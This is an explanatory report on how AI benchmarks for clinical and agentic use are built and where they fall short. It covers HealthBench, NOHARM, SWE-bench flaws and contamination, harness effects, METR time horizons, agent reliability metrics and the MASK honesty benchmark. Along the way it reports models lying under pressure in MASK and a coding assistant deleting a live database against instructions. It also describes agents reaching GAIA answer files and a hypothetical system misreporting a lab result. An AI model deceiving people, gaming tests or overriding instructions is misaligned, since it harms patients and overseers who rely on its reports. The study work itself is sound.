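The questions also make the task easier by setting out the relevant facts and offering a short list of answers, one of them correct. In a prescription renewal, by contrast, the important fact may be a blood test that is missing from the record. The score also counts every mistake equally, regardless of how much harm it could do.

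Results on more realistic material are worse. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, a study of 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical data, where even the strongest models were unreliable at tasks resembling everyday documentation. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation in which 5 to 13 per cent of chatbot answers to real patients' questions were unsafe.

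### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test models on realistic conversations instead of examination questions. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria, developed by 262 physicians in 60 countries. Each conversation ends where the model has to reply and has its own rubric, which lists what the reply should or should not contain. Each criterion carries positive or negative points (*TheraAgent*, 2026). Another model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible points.

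Suppose a patient asks which painkiller she can take with her blood thinner. A hypothetical rubric gives 10 points for warning her about bleeding, 6 for naming a safer drug, 2 for asking about her dose and 2 for listing the signs of a bleed. It deducts 8 points for advising her to stop the blood thinner. A reply that does all five things earns 12 points out of 20, or 60 per cent. A reply that only gives the warning and asks about the dose earns the same score, although it is merely incomplete and the longer reply could cause a stroke. Adding up points lets helpful content offset dangerous advice, much as a health benefit could offset a lie in the scoring that Kazeev and Phan reject.

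The Decoder, a technology news site, reported when the benchmark launched that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored replies by physicians. Physicians could still improve answers from models available in September 2024. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the best average score had doubled within a year, but that worst-case performance was about a third lower than the average, with emergencies and requests for missing information among the weak points. The benchmark includes a "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations for models that do well on the rest.

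A successor, HealthBench Professional, covers the tasks that clinicians themselves bring to a chatbot. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) also had physicians answer every task, matched by specialty, with web access and no time limit. These were the scores at launch:

| Respondent | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
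| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Cheaper models have since caught up. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant, which it made available to free users in May 2026, does about as well as its frontier models on a group of health tests that includes this one.

The score of 59.0 is not the percentage of cases that the system handles correctly. The cases are also deliberately difficult. About a third come from physicians trying to make models fail, and the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). If hard cases made up 10 per cent of a clinic's work and 35 per cent of the test, a model that scored 40 on hard cases and 80 on the others would average 66 on the test and 76 on the clinic's cases. In a clinic with sicker patients,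 the test could instead overstate the model's performance.

The comparison with physicians is more impressive because everyone faced the same cases, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that the recommended grader is GPT-5.4, which also produced the two best scores. A rubric may also penalize a physician for omitting obvious steps from a short note to a colleague. *MedRealMM* (2026) reports that physicians who had time to deliberate beat the strongest model on a different rubric-based test, which used Chinese online consultations with images. Each result holds for particular cases, rubrics and instructions to the doctors, so it would be rash to generalize from either.

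### Who marks the answers

These tests use physicians' judgment as the reference standard, and physicians disagree. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians judged whether answers met the same criteria. Their agreement was 0.756 on a scale where 1 is perfect and tossing a coin gives about 0.5. On the overlapping English cases, physicians agreed with each other at 0.728. The grading models agreed with physicians at about 0.67, which is close to the agreement between physicians, though that isn't very high either.

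Differences between graders matter less for an average score than for a verdict on a single reply. *MedRealMM* had three models from different companies grade the same answers, and their mean scores differed by less than 3 per cent. But when *When Rubrics Fail* had three graders compare pairs of HealthBench results, all three agreed on a win, tie or loss for only 37.7 per cent of the pairs. A grader's errors partly cancel out over thousands of criteria, so a buyer can put some weight on a ranking with wide gaps, but much less on the verdict about a single reply.

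Rubrics helped in *LiveMedBench* (2026), where a model that graded by rubric had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a model that gave only an overall mark. *JHealthBench-L* reports a second grader's ranking whenever the main grader and the system under test come from the same developer, to guard against models favouring their own answers.

### NOHARM

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, set out to measure the harm that medical advice could do. They built 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from 4,356 real consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor had written to ask a specialist about a patient. They changed the details so that nobody could identify the patients. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug, and her doctor asks whether she can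 continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested cautiously trying the drug again.

For each case, eight models proposed good and bad actions that a doctor might take. After merging duplicates, Wu and colleagues had 4,249 actions, and three physicians independently rated each one from 1 to 9. A 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 means that omitting it could. A rating counted as severe only if it was unanimous. An automated grader then matched each model's free-text plan to the list. The grader agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.80 and 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

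The main score combines precision, the share of a plan's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. If a case calls for one action of each kind and the plan omits only the severe one, recall is 9/33, or 27 per cent. If it omits only the mild one, recall is 32/33, or 97 per cent. An unweighted score would be two-thirds both times. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two,

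F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so a plan can't make up for missing the critical step by being right about everything it does mention.

This is a clear improvement on counting all mistakes equally. But Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they gave stable model rankings, not because anyone had judged a severe harm to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. A clinic that thinks a fatal bleed is 5,000 times as bad as a wasted appointment would need different weights.

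One study tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 per cent, and the clinical tools did best. Doing nothing would have carried such potential in 37 per cent of cases, so the worst model reduced that share by only about a third. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. The study also tested 101 generalist physicians, and even those who had help from GPT-5.4 scored below frontier models working alone.

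These are rates of potential harm, calculated on the assumption that someone follows the advice as if it were complete. Omitting a test does no harm if the doctor would have ordered it anyway, and Wu and colleagues found that their grader was strict about steps that a plan implied but didn't state. However, the requirement for unanimity lowers the rate. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates of events in real clinics.

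The benchmark also provides less evidence than its 1,100 items suggest. Each case has ten variants, and results on variants of the same case are strongly correlated, with a coefficient between 0.5 and 0.85. After the usual correction for clustered data, the 1,100 items are equivalent to between about 116 and 183 independent ones. By the rule of three, a system that made no severe errors on the benchmark could still have a true severe-error rate as high as 1.6 to 2.6 per cent on cases of this kind.

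### Wrong answer keys

A computer can check a program by running it, so programming might seem easier to test reliably than medicine. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix a reported bug in real open-source software. It succeeds if its fix passes tests that it can't see. Three experts checked each of the 500 problems before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check of the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a repair that used any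 other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked work that the description didn't mention. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical routine, but the tests also checked repairs to two others.

About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are flawed. A perfect programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements would therefore score about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so much of the apparent room for improvement was due to faults in the test.

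OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so it was bound to find mainly flaws that lower scores. Tests that accept incorrect repairs are more worrying for high-stakes use, but they would be among the problems that models pass. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later found serious flaws in about 30 per cent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed.

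### Training on the test

Language models train on internet text that includes many benchmarks and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. In the same audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns to test for memorized content from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or details of the problem text. Gemini could reproduce the description and the official fix when given only a problem's identification number.

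Contamination and bad answer keys make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter being added in a later version of the software. A capable model that did not recall this would fail the problem. The score therefore partly measures exposure to the answers, though the audit does not establish how much that exposure raised it.

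Keeping some questions secret makes contamination easier to detect. Wu and colleagues published 30 per cent of their cases and withheld the rest. They then deliberately contaminated two models with the published cases and answers. Both scored almost perfectly on the public part and much lower on the private part. None of the models in their main results showed such a gap, which is good evidence that they hadn't memorized the public cases. The comparison wouldn't reveal a leak of the private cases, since a model that had seen both parts would score similarly on both.

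### The software around the model

A model takes a test through a harness, software that gives it the tasks, stores what it has done so far and passes on its answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for one model on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

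The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations to fit the context window.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
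| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. OpenAI had already reported, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations made a similar difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Many accounts of the Astra launch nevertheless compared its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison mixes the effects of a better model and better software. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

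ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which seems right. The common harness is fairer for comparing models, while the adapter gives a better idea of what a finished product can do. A clinic buys a finished product, so it should want a test of that product rather than of the model alone. GPT-5.4 and the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians differed by 11 points, which supports the same conclusion. The finished product doesn't always score higher, though. Wu and colleagues typed some of their cases by hand into commercial products, and the product scored lower wherever they also had a result from the programming interface. However, the two rounds took place at different times, and the companies may have changed their systems in between.

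### Whether the test measures the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can lack it even with a perfect answer key, secret questions and fair software. Wu and colleagues mention that models have earned high scores on medical questions that depend on a scan or photograph, even when nobody gave them the picture. Some confidently described the missing images. These scores didn't measure skill at reading scans, and the models could presumably work out the answers from the wording of the questions.

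To find out how common such weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About 78 per cent defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a difference in scores was real or due to chance. About 53 per cent offered evidence that the test measured what its designers said it did.

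Their example of a bad sample is AIME, an American mathematics competition that benchmark designers often reuse. Contestants can't bring calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with, and a high score doesn't show how well a system handles arithmetic with awkward ones. A drug-dosing test could have a similar flaw if it were built from textbook problems in which every patient weighs 70 kilograms.

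The review stops in 2024, so it leaves out HealthBench, NOHARM and most of the tests that developers now quote. When two reviewers read the same papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The individual percentages are therefore rough, but the errors would have to be very large for practice to be good overall.

Designers can check validity with data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different tests of one ability should correlate (convergent validity), and should do so more strongly than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Suppose a vendor offers a test of "medication safety". If models that do well on it also make few mistakes in real prescription renewals, that is convergent evidence. If their scores correlate just as strongly with scores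 on a general reading test, the vendor may simply have measured reading ability.

### Time horizons and the 50 per cent bar

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a different kind of score. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. A curve of this kind can be written as

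P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The hours are human hours, and the model itself may finish much sooner or later.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 per cent on the same suite of tasks. These two figures imply a k of about 0.58, which we can use to extend the curve to the success rates that high-stakes work needs.

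| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 min | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 7 min | curve extended |
| 95% | 2 min | curve extended |
| 99% | 7 seconds | curve extended |

The seven-second horizon in the last row is not credible, because no useful task is that short and a different curve through the same midpoint would give a very different answer. If the model had a fixed chance of going wrong in each minute of human work, for instance, its 99 per cent horizon would be about 4 minutes. The data don't determine how the model behaves at success rates this high. To show 99 per cent success at one task length, METR would need the model to complete about 300 tasks of that length without a failure, which is more tasks than its suite held at all lengths combined.

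The fixed-chance curve would put the 80 per cent horizon at 93 minutes, more than three times what METR found. So the model must fail at a fair number of tasks that people finish quickly, and giving it only short jobs would not make it dependable.

METR has good reason to prefer the 50 per cent mark, because the middle of such a curve is the easiest part to locate from a limited number of tasks and works well for tracking progress between models. Newer models have longer horizons, though METR did not regard its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. For a clinic, however, a 50 per cent horizon measures only capability. Even the 80 per cent horizon allows one failure in five, which is a hundred times the rate the clinic could accept if a wrong renewal were 500 times as bad as a wasted appointment.

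### What benchmarks are good for

Despite these faults, people rely on benchmarks mainly because no other method can test new systems as fast as they are released. Wu and colleagues ran 45 language models through cases that 29 physicians had put a great deal of work into rating, and testing the next model will take only computer time. A panel of doctors reading each new system's answers from scratch could not match that pace. Every system also faces the same cases under the same rules, so a buyer can compare two products without wondering whether one of them had easier cases.

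Benchmarks are also much better at showing that a system is unfit for use than at showing that it is fit. Suppose a clinic will accept severe errors in at most 1 per cent of cases. Showing that a system meets this standard takes about 300 cases without a severe error, but 5 severe errors in the first 100 cases are enough to reject it, because a system that met the standard would make that many errors only about one time in 300. A system that fails on tidy written cases is unlikely to do better on real records.

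This argument holds only if the failures are genuine. Narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct repairs, and a buyer who saw only the Standard harness results would have underestimated what Astra could do with the right software. Before rejecting a system, someone should read a sample of its failures to check that they are the system's fault. Reading twenty or thirty will often be enough to expose a bad answer key, and is far less work than judging 3,000 renewals.

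A test that is easy to run is also useful whenever the vendor changes the model. The clinic can rerun a private set of past renewals overnight and compare the result with last month's. A sharp drop is a good reason to stop the update until somebody has found the cause. If the score stays the same, the new version may still have lost some ability the set doesn't cover, so the clinic would need to keep adding cases, starting with those that went wrong in use.

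## Repeated and altered test runs

A benchmark score usually comes from one attempt at each task, with one wording of the instructions and all software working. In actual use, the same request arrives on different days and in different words, sometimes while a database is down. Testers can measure how much this variation affects the score by running each task several times and deliberately changing the conditions.

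In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated and altered test runs of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a booking database. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries assess dangerous machinery, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it still works when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how much harm its failures do.

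Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability of running without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think it is too early to apply this definition to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or which requests an agent will receive. That is true of a general assistant with access to the whole web. The definition is easier to apply to a system that only renews prescriptions, since a clinic can list what counts as a failure and sample the requests.

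### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each decide 80 per cent of prescription requests correctly. One is steady and gets the same 80 per cent right on every run. The other is erratic and has a 0.8 chance of getting any request right, independently on each run. An evaluator can't tell them apart from a single run of the test.

Let p be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of

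(2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The steady agent therefore has a consistency of 1, and the erratic agent has a consistency of 0.36 (0.6²).

Another measure, pass^k, comes from τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. It is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k attempts. If the attempts are independent, this equals the average of pᵏ across tasks, where p is the agent's chance of solving a given task in one attempt. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts, so it measures capability.

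| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Solved at least once in five runs (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Solved in all five runs (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| Right by majority vote of five runs | 80% | 94% |

Real agents fall between these two. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78 per cent of its tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 per cent all ten times. It therefore solved roughly 42 per cent of the tasks in some attempts but not in others.

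A clinic could deploy the steady agent behind a filter that screens out the patients it fails, because they are always the same ones. A filter would not lower the erratic agent's error rate, which is one in five whichever patients get through. Filtering the steady agent's cases works only if somebody can recognise the bad ones beforehand. If its failures had nothing visible in common, they would be just as dangerous, and rerunning the test would only produce the same wrong answers.

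Repetition can partly make up for the erratic agent's errors. The clinic could run it five times on each request and take the majority answer, or run it twice, act only when the answers agree, and send the other 32 per cent of requests to a doctor. Either way, about 94 per cent of the automated decisions would be right. Neither method improves the steady agent. However, voting suits only decisions that the agent recommends and doesn't carry out, since an agent that acts on its own decisions could cancel a booking on the first run, before the votes are counted. Voting also depends on errors being independent, and a real agent that misreads a confusing record once will probably misread it again.

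### The twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues divide their four dimensions into twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task succeed or fail alike |
| | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
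| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy kept when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when field names and data formats change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
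| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The robustness metrics are ratios. Prompt robustness is

min(accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with the original instructions, 1),

so an agent that drops from 80 to 68 per cent scores 0.85. A ratio of averages can miss a lot of change. If rewording makes an agent fail ten requests that it used to get right, and get right ten that it used to fail, the ratio is still 1, although 20 patients have received a different decision. A clinic should count those changed decisions as well.

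For predictability, the agent states a confidence c between 0 and 1 after each task, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The Brier score, which statisticians normally report as an error, becomes

1 − average of (c − y)².

An agent gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of success, as under scoring rules that reward a model for admitting uncertainty. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.80 if it always claims to be certain. If it always states 80 per cent, it scores 0.84 and is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor still can't tell which of its decisions to check. If it states 95 per cent when it is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong, it scores 0.98. Discrimination measures only how well the agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than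 a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5.

The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst counts.

Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, robustness and Brier scores. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because catastrophic violations are rare, and averages hide rare events. Suppose an agent scores 0.80, 0.95 and 0.80 on the other three dimensions, for an average of 0.85, and does something catastrophic in one task in 100. Its safety score is 0.99, and including it would raise the agent's overall reliability to 0.885.

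They are right to treat safety as a hard limit instead, but the safety score has a milder version of the same defect. An agent that commits four low-severity violations in 100 tasks also scores 0.99, so a limit on this score would treat four misfiled documents the same as one deleted patient database. Limiting the number of severe violations directly would be safer for the clinic.

### What happened with 15 models

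Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 questions in a public part of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. They also used airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. An earlier check had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26.

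Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words where the model allowed it, which left smaller sources of variation such as rounding and server load. GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways that imitated real users, including typos and abbreviations. Other software injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20 per cent and changed details such as date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the records for broken rules.

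Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The team also publishes its scores in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These scales aren't really comparable. The agent with 16.7 per cent accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, one of the higher scores, because it fails so consistently. Even bad agents score high on reliability, which leaves less room for improvement, so the individual metrics are better evidence than the overall trend.

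Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 in the tracker. With five runs per task, these scores mean that, given two runs of the same task, the least consistent agent would succeed on one and fail on the other about 28 per cent of the time, and the most consistent about 8 per cent. Even 8 per cent would be high for a clinic. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action on each run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

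Agents coped well with injected faults and changed formats, but many lost accuracy when GPT-4o reworded the instructions, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive. The fault test may partly explain it. In the procedure they describe, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of success. Only about 2 per cent of calls would then reach the agent as failures, so the high fault scores are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a real outage.

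Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent in Princeton University's tracker has a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than guessing. An agent that can't distinguish one task from another could state its overall success rate a every time and get a Brier score of 1 − a(1 − a). By the tracker's figures, only three of the 15 agents score better than that. The success rate isn't known until the agent has been tested, but for most of these agents, a clinic that has run the test would do better to use that rate than the agent's stated confidence.

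The newest models broke rules less often. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which matters more in a deployed service than a wrong quiz answer.

### Limits, corrections and later results

Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and the same model can score quite differently on each. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold, the software around the model, for each benchmark, and acknowledge that another might produce different results. Their AI judge can also make mistakes. They add that turning off randomness may make agents look more consistent than they would be in products that leave it on.

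The tests are also small. By the rule of three, an agent that solved all 26 airline tasks could still fail on about 11 per cent of similar tasks, and running the same 26 tasks five times barely changes that figure. Five runs are also few for measuring consistency, because an erratic agent can easily get the same result five times by luck. The erratic agent above would average 0.49 on a five-run test, although its long-run consistency is 0.36. This matters little when every agent gets five runs, but a vendor that reported only two would make its product look steadier.

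The preprint's outcome-consistency formula wrongly gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs didn't all agree, so an agent that solved a task four times in five scored the same as one that solved it about half the time. Four outside readers found the mistake, and the final version corrects it. Princeton University also found three ways agents could access the GAIA answers, including a file that listed the correct answer with the question. Fixing these problems and adding newer models didn't change the general finding. The tracker still covers the same 15 models and leaves out Claude Opus 4.8.

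*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) later repeated a different set of 50 tasks and found that results varied between runs on 18 per cent of them for the agent it calls GPT-Sol and on 46 per cent for Sonnet. Overall averages barely moved, because improvements on some tasks offset declines on others. In a larger set of 87 tasks, nearly a quarter of the variation in Sonnet's recorded scores depended on which run the benchmark had happened to save.

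Rabanser and colleagues believe their metrics could have given early warning of several public failures, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. This is plausible, since rewording the instruction might have shown how easily the assistant would ignore it. But they are judging in hindsight, and the claim would be more convincing if low scores had predicted failures nobody yet knew about.

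### Would better models make this unnecessary?

Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability unless accuracy is perfect. Two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways, and a model that does well with the original instructions can do badly when someone rephrases them. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also always consistent. They compare this with fairness, since a classifier that never errs can't err more often for one group than for another. But current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

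The objection is stronger than this reply implies. At average accuracy a, long-run outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80 per cent accuracy, 0.81 at 95 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent, so there is less room for inconsistency as models become more accurate. The four most accurate agents in the tracker also rank as the top four for overall reliability.

Still, the reply seems right for high-stakes use. Two agents in the tracker each succeed about half the time. One keeps 96 per cent of its accuracy under rewording but has an outcome consistency of 0.55, while the other keeps 87 per cent and has a consistency of 0.67. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss these differences. A clinic whose system is 99 per cent accurate still gets 100 wrong decisions in 10,000 requests, and it has to know whether the system would fail on the same patients again before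 it can tell whether they can be screened out.

Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but of little use. They reply that users can weight the metrics differently or drop some, which is another reason to be wary of the overall average.

### Stricter requirements for more autonomous systems

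Rabanser and colleagues propose that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should have to be. A programmer can read an assistant's code and discard bad suggestions before using it, but nobody is there to catch the errors of an agent that answers customers or changes a database by itself. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but shouldn't work alone. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a closed trial into real use, but they don't say what those scores should be.

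One way to set a limit on a system's errors is to start from the share that a human reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches a share v, the system can make 1/(1 − v) times as many errors as an unsupervised one before the same number get through. The reviewing physician in the prescription example catches 80 per cent, so the system can make five times as many. If a busier physician catches only half, it can make only twice as many, and the clinic might have to withdraw a system that was acceptable the month before. An inconsistent suggestion to a human reviewer can still be dangerous when the reviewer misses one error in five, although Rabanser and colleagues describe it as "merely annoying, not dangerous".

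Other papers have begun to turn these ideas into requirements. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the test runs begin, so that nobody can choose a threshold the agent has already passed. It also keeps the metrics separate instead of combining them into one score. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering power grids, vehicles, computing and communication networks, calls for something like the graded certification used in aviation and carmaking. The survey ties reliability to stated operating conditions and to a failure rate acceptable for the particular use.

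Al-Refai and colleagues also point to a car industry standard that requires a system to detect when it has left its operating conditions and switch to a safe fallback. For the prescription system, the fallback would be to refer the patient to a doctor. Most of the 15 agents were poor judges of their own chances of success, so the clinic shouldn't rely on the agent's confidence to detect when a referral is needed. Ordinary software can check whether a blood test is missing from the record, and it will give the same answer every time.

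## Honesty tests and the case for a separate honesty standard

Suppose the prescription system tells the reviewing physician that a patient's kidney test is normal, but the record contains an abnormal result. The system may have misread the record, or it may have read it correctly and reported something else, perhaps because training rewarded it for getting renewals approved. A test that only compares the report with the record would mark the report wrong in both cases. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the system itself represents as true. The clinic needs to know which happened because improving how the system reads records would fix the first problem but not the second.

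### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test on this comparison. They published 1,000 of its 1,500 examples and held back the rest. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent.

To find the model's belief, the testers ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions that depend on the same fact. If the answers conflict or the model doesn't know, they record that it has no belief.

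A separate prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure that MASK uses. For example, a prompt may ask for invented statistics, supply a half-written draft that already contains a falsehood, or ask the model to stand by something false it wrote earlier.

Another language model then reads the answers and records which version of the proposition each one asserts. Vague phrases such as "some people say" don't count as assertions. Ordinary code compares the pressured answer with the belief to score honesty, and the belief with the facts to score accuracy.

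The scoring would work as follows if a drug did interact with a patient's blood thinner and the system was under pressure from its instructions to keep renewals moving.

| Answer to neutral questions | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interacts | Interacts | Honest and accurate |
| Interacts | Doesn't interact | Lie |
| Doesn't interact | Doesn't interact | Honest mistake |
| Doesn't interact | Interacts | Lie that happens to be true |
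| Interacts | Vague, or refuses | Evasion, not counted as a lie |
| Inconsistent | Either | No belief, so no lie |

An accuracy test based only on answers given under pressure could not distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, and it would give full marks to a lie that happened to be true.

### What MASK found

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Among the ten in their main table, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5 per cent. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or lacked a belief in at least 27 per cent. When it had a belief and committed to an answer, it still lied more than a third of the time.

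Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) but had lower honesty scores (a correlation of −0.60). Some of this decline may come from the scoring. Smaller models gave inconsistent neutral answers more often, and an answer can't count as a lie when the model has no belief on the question, so a model that knows little can still score well on honesty. The safer conclusion is only that scale alone doesn't make models honest. Simple remedies helped a little. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small Llama models by 12 and 9 points.

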